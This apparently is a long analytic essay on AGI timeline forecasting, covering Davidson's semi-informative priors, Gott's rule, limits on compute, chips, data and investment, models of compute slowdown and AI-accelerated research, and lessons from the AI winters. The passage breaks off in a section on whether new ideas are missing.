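Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. His preferred value is 1/300. At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, that makes the chance of AGI in the next year 1/370, or 0.270%. Another year without it makes the chance 1/371, a drop of less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who started at 1/300 would have given 70 years without AGI an 81% chance, so they learn little from those years.

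The chance of success within the next m years is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). This table uses that formula, with one trial per calendar year since 1956:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2100, from the end of 2020 | By 2100, after an empty 2030 | By 2100, after an empty 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 48% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
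| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 6% | 5% |

The figures in the 2100 columns fall from left to right mostly because fewer years remain before 2100. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 2.6% at the end of 2026 and still 2.5% at the end of 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The median moves two years later for every year without AGI, from 2395 to 2423, but this hardly matters when it is already so far away.

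A second setting controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, after the imaginary sunrise in Laplace's rule. With v virtual successes, the formula becomes 1/(1/f + n/v), so a smaller v makes each failure count for more. Suppose f is 1/100. Fifty failures then lower the yearly chance to 1/150 if v is 1, but to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was an overreaction, since fifty failures wouldn't be very surprising, and he preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. The choice makes little difference to the forecast for 2036 but a lot to the chance that AGI takes extremely long. With f at 1/300, the chance, before any failures, that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3% if v is 1 and 12% if v is 0.5.

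### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The choice of f matters most and is the hardest to defend. Davidson looked at four reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that might resemble AGI.

The reference class he trusted most was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he lowered his estimate to a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, which gives a 25% chance in the first century. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50 for the first year. The best data is on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

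The other two classes set upper limits on f. Developments that transform work and society have been so rare that he put f below 1/130. Scientists are also trying to build many transformative technologies at once, so a high f for each would imply an implausible number arriving every decade. That suggested a limit of about 1/100.

His reviewers proposed quite different comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the wait between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers. He didn't work out what f these would imply. In response to the general worry, he argues that a forecaster should weigh several weak comparisons together, and that alchemy deserves different settings, with a lower f, an earlier start and a higher chance of being impossible. These settings keep the method from giving silly answers about alchemy, but only because the forecaster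 has already judged AGI to be more feasible. He admits that his numbers could reasonably be out by a factor of three in either direction, and that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly harder to meet.

### When the effort began

Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 leaves far fewer failures. By one estimate, 2000 is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as the human brain has. With f at 1/100, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. With f at 1/300, the chance rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the failures had not lowered it much.

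Someone could also argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a full attempt lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. Davidson answers that ancient years should count less than modern ones. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 equaled 139 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate was about 3%.

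Another problem with the start date is that AI might have been a passing fad in 1956, so treating it as a serious scientific field from the outset uses hindsight. He accepts this and changes the thought experiment so that the isolated forecaster knows in advance that the field will last. This seems reasonable, though it means that the prior depends a little more on later history than it first appears to.

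### Years, research or computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson tried two alternatives. One counts a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%, and the other counts a trial each time the computing power used to develop the largest AI system grows by 1%.

He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much effort AGI would take. If each year of one researcher's work were a trial, and the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, nearly all the probability would fall within about twenty years. After a thousand years without AGI, the forecaster would be as confident as ever that it would arrive in the next year.

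To set f for research, he asked how fast an ordinary field grows. The effective number of researchers in the US grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. A year of AI research therefore counts for about two and a half ordinary years, which doubles the 2036 estimate from 4% to 8%.

For computing power he used several methods. One drew on an OpenAI finding about image recognition to treat five doublings of computing power as worth one doubling of research. Two others used biology. The first gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, his estimate of the computation a brain does by the age of 30. The second puts the even chance at 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. The evolutionary method nevertheless gives the higher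 probability for 2036, because it counts failures only from 10²¹ operations, a level AI had passed recently, and so includes hardly any.

| What counts as a trial | By 2036: low | By 2036: central | By 2036: high | By 2100: central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | about 20% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | about 20–35% |
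| All three, with some chance that AGI is impossible | 1% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

(In the last column, Davidson gives only the combined figure. The others follow from his formula and his growth assumptions. His low and high combined figures for 2100 are 5% and 35%.)

With this way of counting, the evidence from a year without AGI depends on how much the largest training run grew. On his conversion between research and computing power, one doubling of the largest run counts for about three ordinary years and a tenfold increase for about eleven. If the largest run grows tenfold in a year and AGI still doesn't arrive, the forecaster has seen about eleven failures instead of one, and should lower the chance for the next trial by more. If the largest run doesn't grow at all, there has been no trial, so the forecaster learns nothing. A 2030 without AGI is therefore stronger evidence against AGI being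 near if it comes at the end of a boom than if it comes after a slump.

The boom would also have made AGI more likely to arrive in those years. The chance of AGI afterwards depends on whether the inputs keep growing, which many forecasters doubt. If they stop growing, trials become rarer and much of the remaining probability falls in the very distant future. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then levels off. In that case, the chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort is 67%, and the chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years is still 41%. So a forecaster who reached the early 22nd century without AGI would give it less than a 40% chance of arriving in the following million years.

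### The chance that AGI is impossible

All the versions so far imply that AGI will come eventually if people keep increasing the effort. Davidson allows for AGI being impossible by giving that some initial probability, which rises with each failure. This covers only part of the probability that AGI never arrives, since people might also stop trying to build it or die out first, even if it is possible.

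If the weight on AGI being impossible starts at 20% and f is 1/300, the weight rises to 23% by the end of 2020, and to 24% by the end of 2040 if there is still no AGI. But if f is 1/10, it had already reached 67% by 2020. Someone who expected AGI to be easy would conclude from its absence that it probably can't be done. He took this as a reason to avoid such high values of f.

The same updating applies to every setting you are unsure about. If you start with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. Your estimate for 2036 is then 5.4%, instead of the 9.5% you would get by keeping the weights equal.

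His combined estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen. At a constant yearly chance, the shorter period alone would lower the probability to about 5.6%.

### Gott's rule as a rival

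Gott's rule needs even less information. Its median guess is that a thing will last as long again as it already has. If something has lasted a years, the rule gives a chance of t/(a + t) that it will end within the next t years. The search for AGI was 70 years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median arrival date of 2096. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the median moves to 2104, and if it has not arrived by 2040, the median moves to 2124. The chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 51% in 2026 to 49% in 2030 and 42% in 2040.

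These figures are close to Laplace's because both rules have the weakness of ignoring any prior belief that the task is hard. Gott's rule does so because it is the formula above with f set to 1. Davidson points out that the elapsed time becomes a good guide only when something has gone on much longer than anyone expected, and with f at 1/300, seventy years isn't nearly long enough.

Gott's rule also predicts when the search for AGI will end, but a search can end because people abandon it. Treating the median end date as the date AGI arrives assumes that the search succeeds.

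### What the prior leaves out

None of these methods takes into account what AI systems can do. If 2030 passed without AGI, they would give the same result whether the best system that year could do everything except learn a new job or couldn't hold a conversation. Davidson deliberately left this evidence out so that people could add it afterwards. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the odds for the next few years, while expert surveys and a colleague's forecast based on computing power pointed to somewhat higher odds over the coming decades.

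A related objection is that AGI may need several breakthroughs, which would make a constant chance of success unrealistic. He tested versions with many separate requirements and found that, after a few decades, their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple version's. But this holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many requirements remain. Suppose we know that three unrelated problems have gone unsolved since 1956, and we apply Laplace's rule to each. The chance of solving all three by 2036 is then 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single problem, but it rises to 22% by 2120. Knowing that several things are missing therefore makes AGI very unlikely soon but leaves a substantial chance of it later. He considered it aggressive to assume that the problems are unrelated, since solving some of them would normally tell us something about the rest.

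Forecasts that AGI will come soon now rest mostly on the evidence he set aside. 80,000 Hours gives AGI a better-than-even chance by 2035, while his model, updated for 2025 passing without AGI, gives 4.6% by 2036. His definition is a little stricter because it includes cost, but that can't account for such a large gap. The gap comes mainly from what people have seen AI systems do and how quickly they expect those systems to improve. If 2030 or 2040 passes without AGI, that part of the forecast will come into question. A forecaster who discarded all of it would return to roughly 2.5% per decade with f at 1/300, or 5% with f at 1/100. Few people should go that far, because a machine that can already do most cognitive tasks is still evidence that the rest may be possible, even if it took longer than expected.

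## Forecasts based on how fast computing power and research can grow

Many people who expect AGI soon also think that if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year will drop. Both beliefs rest on how quickly companies are increasing the money, chips, electricity and staff they devote to AI. Such fast growth makes AGI more likely to arrive in the next few years than in other years, but companies can't keep it up for long.

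Forecasters usually measure this growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make a twelvefold annual increase. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative figure of tenfold. On either estimate, effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year.

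### Why the next few years could be special

Carl Shulman, who advised Davidson on another report about AI progress, explained the reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He starts by assuming that we don't know how much computing power AGI needs. It almost certainly needs more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, which is roughly what the first AI researchers had. He thinks it is unlikely to need more than it would take to rerun evolution by brute force with a few obvious shortcuts. Many orders of magnitude lie between these limits, and someone with no idea where AGI falls should give each order of magnitude about the same probability.

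The computing power used in AI grew by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2023. A little over half of that growth took 58 years, up to 2010, and the rest took 13. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance to the evolutionary limit in roughly ten years. So if AGI is ever going to arrive, it has about a 50% chance of arriving during the scale-up. In symbols:

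Yearly chance of AGI ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude covered that year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher and investor, used to distrust forecasts that favoured this decade because people so often wrongly believe they live at a special time. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he says he changed his mind once he saw that his uncertainty should be about orders of magnitude rather than years. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade even at its best. He expected about five in the four years after GPT-4, and more than ten over the decade.

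He thinks this speed comes from one-time gains. Developers have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or more, but after a trillion or so, their spending can grow little faster than the economy, which grows 2% a year. Chip designers have moved from general-purpose processors to specialised AI chips, and soon there will be little left to specialise. AI companies are also hiring so many talented scientists and engineers that they will eventually run out of candidates. Aschenbrenner accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date for AGI, but he thinks everyone's single most likely year should be late this decade or soon after. He called this view "this decade or bust".

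Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, used nearly the same words in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), although he doubts that AI will transform the economy in the next few years. He thinks progress after 2030 will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and that researchers will already have found the easiest improvements, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters". He adds that "bust" is an exaggeration and that he only means a lower chance each year.

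Benjamin Todd, who wrote the October 2026 review for 80,000 Hours, expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. His very rough estimates are 40% for a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, 30% for a medium one, in which this happens before 2036, and 30% for everything else. These figures assume no major pause, and he warns that they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

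In Todd's forecast, if the fast scenario doesn't happen, the medium one has a 50% chance (30 of the remaining 60 percentage points). If the fast scenario covers 2027–2029, the yearly chance of AGI is about 16% in those years and 11% in 2030–2035, which is only a modest drop. Any collapse in the yearly chance has to come after 2035. Todd thinks AI might be so close to AGI by 2030 that even slower progress would be enough to reach it.

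### A worked example

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI needs at most twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and spreads that probability evenly, with about 6.7% on each order of magnitude. The other 20% covers AGI needing more than that or never arriving. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the end of 2030 and only doubles each year after that.

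| Year, if AGI has not arrived before it | Growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI per order of magnitude | Chance of AGI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12x | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 2028 | 12x | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 2029 | 12x | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 2030 | 12x | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| 2031 | 2x | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 2041 | 2x | 13.0% | 3.9% |

The chance of AGI per order of magnitude of computing power keeps rising, because each one that passes without AGI leaves fewer in which it could arrive. But the yearly chance falls by more than two thirds in 2031, because yearly growth in computing power slows from a twelvefold increase, which covers 1.08 orders of magnitude, to a doubling, which covers only 0.3.

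This forecast's median date for AGI is initially mid-2041. It moves to late 2048 if 2030 passes without AGI, and to 2053 if 2040 does too. The second move is small because the yearly chance of AGI has already dropped by then and is slowly climbing again.

The forecast depends heavily on the even spread. A forecaster impressed by what AI can already do might put a 60% probability on AGI arriving within the growth expected by the end of 2030, and only 20% on it arriving within the rest of the twelve orders of magnitude. Their yearly chance of AGI would reach 27% in 2030 and then drop to 2%, because of both the years without AGI and the slowdown in growth.

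### When each input runs short

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, judges that rapid growth in computing power, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030. Experts disagree about how long it can last after that, and some limits on this growth are much firmer than others.

According to the November 2026 entries in *Our latest work*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Four more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic alone to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of today's world economy. Unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by then, the growth in spending will have to slow.

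Growth in computing power may slow sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will build in smaller steps, checking whether each one pays off before starting the next. Bigger projects also take longer to complete, so developers can fit fewer of them into a decade.

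Chips look like the hardest limit to get around. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all of the leading AI chips, and about half of its most advanced capacity already goes to AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Until recently, AI could take capacity from mobile phones, but after AI chip production doubles once more, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, which might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by about 50% a year, instead of the three- to fivefold growth of recent years. The 20% figure is based on remarks by a semiconductor analyst and on another group's forecast, so it is much less reliable than sales data.

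Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs grew faster, partly because developers gave them a bigger share of the available chips and ran them for longer. Neither the share nor the length of the runs can keep increasing indefinitely. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Without the longer runs, growth would have been roughly threefold a year rather than 4.8-fold.

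Electricity is a softer limit. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. Building that many power plants would be slow, and regulators might block some. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price.

Developers may already be running short of text to train models on. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, some modern models perform best when trained on far more text than older rules of thumb recommended. The post estimates that a large model trained in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Common Crawl, a copy of the public web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, and much of that was junk. Developers can repeat some of the data, and they now also generate their own by having models solve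 problems and keeping the solutions that a computer can verify. This works well for mathematics and programming, but it is less clear how well it works for running a business.

Growth in the number of researchers will probably last a little longer. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. Since each discovery makes the next one harder, steady progress in algorithms requires a growing workforce. Todd expects the workforce to grow quickly until the end of the decade and more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

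He estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five if growth slows only in computing power, and five to seven if it also slows dramatically in the research workforce. If progress follows effective compute, the five-to-seven-year range means that effective compute grows 2 to 2.7 times a year, so the doubling in the worked example is at the pessimistic end of his range.

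### A model of slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in computing power would affect the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI ability used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research.

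In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is the computing power used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also use computing power. The model has a standard equation from economics for how discoveries accumulate. If computing power for experiments grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that A eventually does too:

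Growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of computing power for experiments

Here λ measures how much more experimenting speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Less computing power therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If developers keep dividing their computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, the growth rates combine into a simple rule:

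Growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

When effective compute rises by 1%, the time horizon rises by e percent. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that e is constant. If they are right, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They checked this against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at different scales. On a graph with logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with computing power in nearly a straight line, flattening slightly at the top. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families.

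Next they use OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers reach the easier ones before growth slows. If the flattening in their graph is real, the delays are longer still, with systems that can do week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. AGI is presumably harder than any of these milestones, so a model like this implies a long tail of late arrival dates even if nothing fundamental is missing.

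However, their dates now look too late. They assumed time horizons double every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports a doubling every four months since 2024. By September 2026 the best systems could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and at the faster rate they would reach month-long tasks in 2028, before most of the expected slowdown. Growth in chip sales didn't speed up to match, so something else must have helped, most likely new methods of training models to reason. The proportional rule is therefore too simple, although slower growth in computing power should still make progress slower than it would otherwise have been.

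### What slow growth can reach by 2040

Even a lower yearly chance of AGI adds up over time. The next table continues the worked example, in which the forecaster has reached the end of 2030 without AGI, and varies how fast effective compute grows after that.

| Yearly growth after 2030 | Chance of AGI in 2031 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | Chance of AGI in 2041, if 2040 passes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
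| 1.5x | 1.6% | 16% | 2.0% |
| 2x | 2.8% | 28% | 3.9% |
| 3x | 4.5% | 45% | 8.1% |
| 4x | 5.6% | 56% | 12.9% |

Even with growth of three times a year, a quarter of today's rate, AGI has nearly an even chance of arriving in the 2030s, so this forecaster considers "this decade or bust" much too strong. Some people go further and think ten more years of better chips and algorithms would probably be enough, so 2040 is unlikely to pass without AGI. They have to assume that AGI needs only a few more orders of magnitude of growth.

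As with Davidson's trials, a decade without AGI counts for less if the inputs grew slowly. If 2040 passes without AGI, the chance that it lies in the rest of the twelve orders of magnitude is 61% if the inputs doubled each year and 36% if they quadrupled. The 12.9% in the table would not last long, because with fourfold growth developers reach the end of the range in 2043.

### If computing power isn't what's missing

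These forecasts assume that AGI depends on the inputs that companies are increasing. It might depend instead on a few deep ideas about how intelligence works, which money can't buy nearly as reliably as it buys chips. Many of the new researchers apply and extend the same existing methods, and if each idea builds on the one before, hiring more people can't speed up progress much. Computing power could then grow by several more orders of magnitude while barely increasing the chance of AGI.

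Shulman's upper limit is open to the same objection. To rerun evolution on a computer, somebody has to design a simulated world in which intelligence evolves, and nobody knows how. A simulation that uses less computing power might leave out whatever led to intelligence on Earth. So some of the probability he places below the limit may belong above it.

A forecaster who takes this view should expect a lower yearly chance of AGI before 2030 and a much smaller drop in that chance afterwards. The drop is smaller because a shortage of lithography machines hardly matters if the pace of new ideas doesn't depend on computing power.

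The missing idea Patel has in mind is a way for language models to improve with practice, as a human employee does. He complained in 2025 that using them is like teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student. He also points out that even ideas that look simple afterwards take time to work out. For example, although training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds easy, OpenAI took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first model trained that way.

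The same episode also supports the optimists, because many people thought AI progress had stalled in 2024 before reasoning models like o1 restarted it. Todd counts a new driver of progress every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. He thinks this is more than luck, because researchers look for a new method when they notice the current one giving smaller returns. He expects at least one new driver by 2030 and notes that researchers are already working on the lack of learning that worries Patel.

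This record is encouraging but short, and it comes from a period when both computing power and the number of researchers were growing very fast. Todd makes his prediction conditional on that growth continuing. New methods can also produce a burst of progress that is hard to repeat. In 2024, training on checkable problems used a tiny share of computing power, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing budgets. It now uses most of the computing power spent on training, so it can grow only as fast as those budgets.

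### AI that speeds up its own development

AI could make up for the shortage of researchers. If AI systems can do research, developers can run more copies instead of hiring more people, and each improvement in the algorithms makes the copies better or cheaper to run. Todd thinks this feedback loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one year.

There are early signs of this, though they come largely from companies describing their own products. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that the boost AI gives to their coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the current gain at AI companies at about twofold. If the trend continued, the gain would reach 20-fold in 2028, which the group thinks is enough to speed up AI progress noticeably. But writing code is only part of research, and if it takes half of somebody's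 time, making it ten times faster less than doubles their output.

The larger dispute is over whether AI research can accelerate without more computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, rather than labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out a runaway loop. On that assumption, a million automated researchers would be of little use without enough chips to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough note, considers this objection one of the strongest but ultimately unconvincing. It gives a good chance that AI research could accelerate without extra hardware. Nobody has tested this directly, but a forecaster's view on it largely determines how steep a drop they should expect after 2030.

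*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development. One of its co-authors made a similar point in reply to Patel's essay. He argued that once AI can outperform the best human programmers, an advance that now seems due in 2032 might arrive in the same year that AI reaches that level. This is mostly why Patel's date for an AI that learns on the job is 2032 and the co-author's is 2028.

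By the end of 2030, though, forecasters would have some evidence about this feedback loop. If AI had greatly accelerated its own development in the late 2020s, AGI would probably have arrived. Its absence would suggest that the loop is weaker than optimists hoped, or that AI isn't yet good enough to start it. In the second case, progress could still be fast in the early 2030s, a possibility that Todd's medium scenario includes. But forecasters who assume as much acceleration in 2031 as they did in 2026 would be ignoring the evidence from those years.

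### If the money stops

Growth could also end early and abruptly if investors lose faith. The December 2025 forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, written for followers of effective altruism (EA), argues that AI is probably a bubble. It describes generative AI as unprofitable and of little practical use to businesses. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that the new method of training on checkable problems would need a million times more total computing power to deliver another jump as large as those between GPT generations. The writer thinks a crash would be a strong sign that people had been too optimistic about AI.

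The evidence from 2026 mostly goes against this. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year by the autumn, so their customers must have found the products useful. 80,000 Hours calculates that the companies' revenue grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. In January the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI's work was impressive for a few sentences but garbage underneath. In May he said that AI agents were finishing in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. Epoch AI was still reporting in November that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. As for Ord's calculation, models trained with the new method went on to saturate some of the hardest mathematics tests, which suggests that a jump between GPT generations is a poor measure of what the method can do.

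A crash is still possible. Revenue is evidence of demand but not of profit, and companies have to pay for data centres well before they know how much the next models will bring in. A company whose computing bill quadruples every year can get into financial trouble even if its sales double. Todd also describes how stagnation could reinforce itself. If AI automates the clearly defined tasks and then stops improving, revenue stops growing, free models catch up, profit margins shrink, and companies can no longer pay for the research that might have restarted progress.

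The chips already installed and the algorithms already discovered would survive a crash. Todd thinks that, even if revenue had stopped growing in 2026, several companies would have had the hardware for a $10 billion training run and been willing to attempt it. Effective compute would probably keep growing, but much more slowly, until investors returned.

How a crash in AI investment should change a forecast depends on its cause. If investors leave because two or three generations of much larger models have hardly improved, that lack of improvement is evidence that AGI is further away. If they leave because of a recession or a rise in interest rates, the crash is little evidence of how hard AGI is. Suppose growth in the worked example falls from 12 to 1.5 times a year at the end of 2028 for financial reasons. By the end of 2030, developers have covered 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4.3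 without reaching AGI. The forecaster should still give AGI a 76% chance of arriving within the original twelve orders of magnitude, compared with 72% after four years of uninterrupted growth. The wait would be longer, but if investment recovered in the 2030s, the years with a high chance of AGI arriving would still come, only later.

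## What the history of AI research says about stalls and new methods

Investors and governments have given up on AI twice. These slumps, known as the AI winters, are the closest thing we have to historical evidence of what happens after AI fails to meet a predicted date.

### The two winters

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Governments funded much of the research and soon wanted results. In 1966 an official American review found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of its funding ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities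 to search became too large. Britain stopped funding AI research at most of its universities, and the Pentagon's research agency also made cuts.

Historians usually date this first winter from about 1974 to 1980. It ended when companies found a use for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One such program checked customers' orders at the computer maker DEC and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation, and the US and Britain raised their spending for fear of falling behind.

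Expert systems then helped bring on the second winter. They were expensive to keep up to date and made absurd mistakes on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project finished in 1992 without reaching its more ambitious goals. By the mid-1990s companies were using AI techniques again, often under other names, but large-scale funding for the original goal of general intelligence returned only after 2012. The recovery took less than ten years or about 25, depending on what counts as recovery.

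Researchers had the method that ended the second winter before that winter began. They popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, in 1986, but it took another 26 years of faster chips and bigger datasets before neural networks clearly beat their rivals at recognising images. Similarly, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, largely by searching more moves than earlier programs could. In both cases researchers had the basic idea long before they had the hardware it needed, and hardware kept improving throughout the winter.

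There have only been two AI winters, though, and both hit a small field funded mostly by grants and early sales. AI companies that earn around $100 billion a year could stagnate for a long time without losing their researchers.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. For each of the 95, they calculated how many years ahead the predicted date was, and compared the results for experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed.

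More than a third of the predictions cluster about 15 to 25 years ahead, but most fall outside that range, so it is an exaggeration to say that people always predict AI will be that far off. The three groups' predictions looked much alike, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

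In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that the comparison with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as showing whether the person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. They agreed that it was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the same people by occupation, it did find differences. For example, people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

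After this correction, the predictions still cluster at twenty years, but they are public statements, and somebody who thinks AI is 300 years away has little reason to make one. So the cluster may reflect who makes predictions more than what researchers believed.

Suppose a forecaster had said every year since 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within twenty years. That implies a constant yearly chance of about 3.4%, and about a 9% chance of reaching 2026 without AGI. The absence of AGI is therefore evidence against that repeated forecast, though not overwhelming evidence. It is much weaker evidence against a forecaster who expected a long wait at first and now expects a short one because AI systems have improved.

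### How often a new method arrives

Since the second winter, AI has changed its methods several times. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took over the field. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debate the next two changes in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained partly on human ratings of its answers, in November 2022, and o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

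These changes seem to be coming faster, with gaps of five, five and two years, but the later ones are also smaller. Deep learning replaced much of what came before it, while ChatGPT and o1 kept the transformer.

If new methods arrive at random at a steady average rate, the three changes in the 14 years after AlexNet are compatible with a rate of anything from one every year and a half to one every 23 years (a 95% interval). If only deep learning was a big enough change to count as a new paradigm, then one change in the 70 years since 1956 is compatible with anything from one every 13 years to one every 2,800 or so. The choice of which changes to count affects the estimate more than any of the statistics do.

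It is also hard to say when a paradigm arrives. Backpropagation had been widely known for 26 years when it became dominant, so if AGI needs another paradigm, a neglected paper may already describe it.

### The case that ideas are missing

In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord says that a great deal depends on whether AI research is mainly hill-climbing, by which he means making small changes to current systems and keeping the ones that help. If hill-climbing is enough to reach AGI, AI systems may soon be able to do most of this research themselves, and progress could be explosive.

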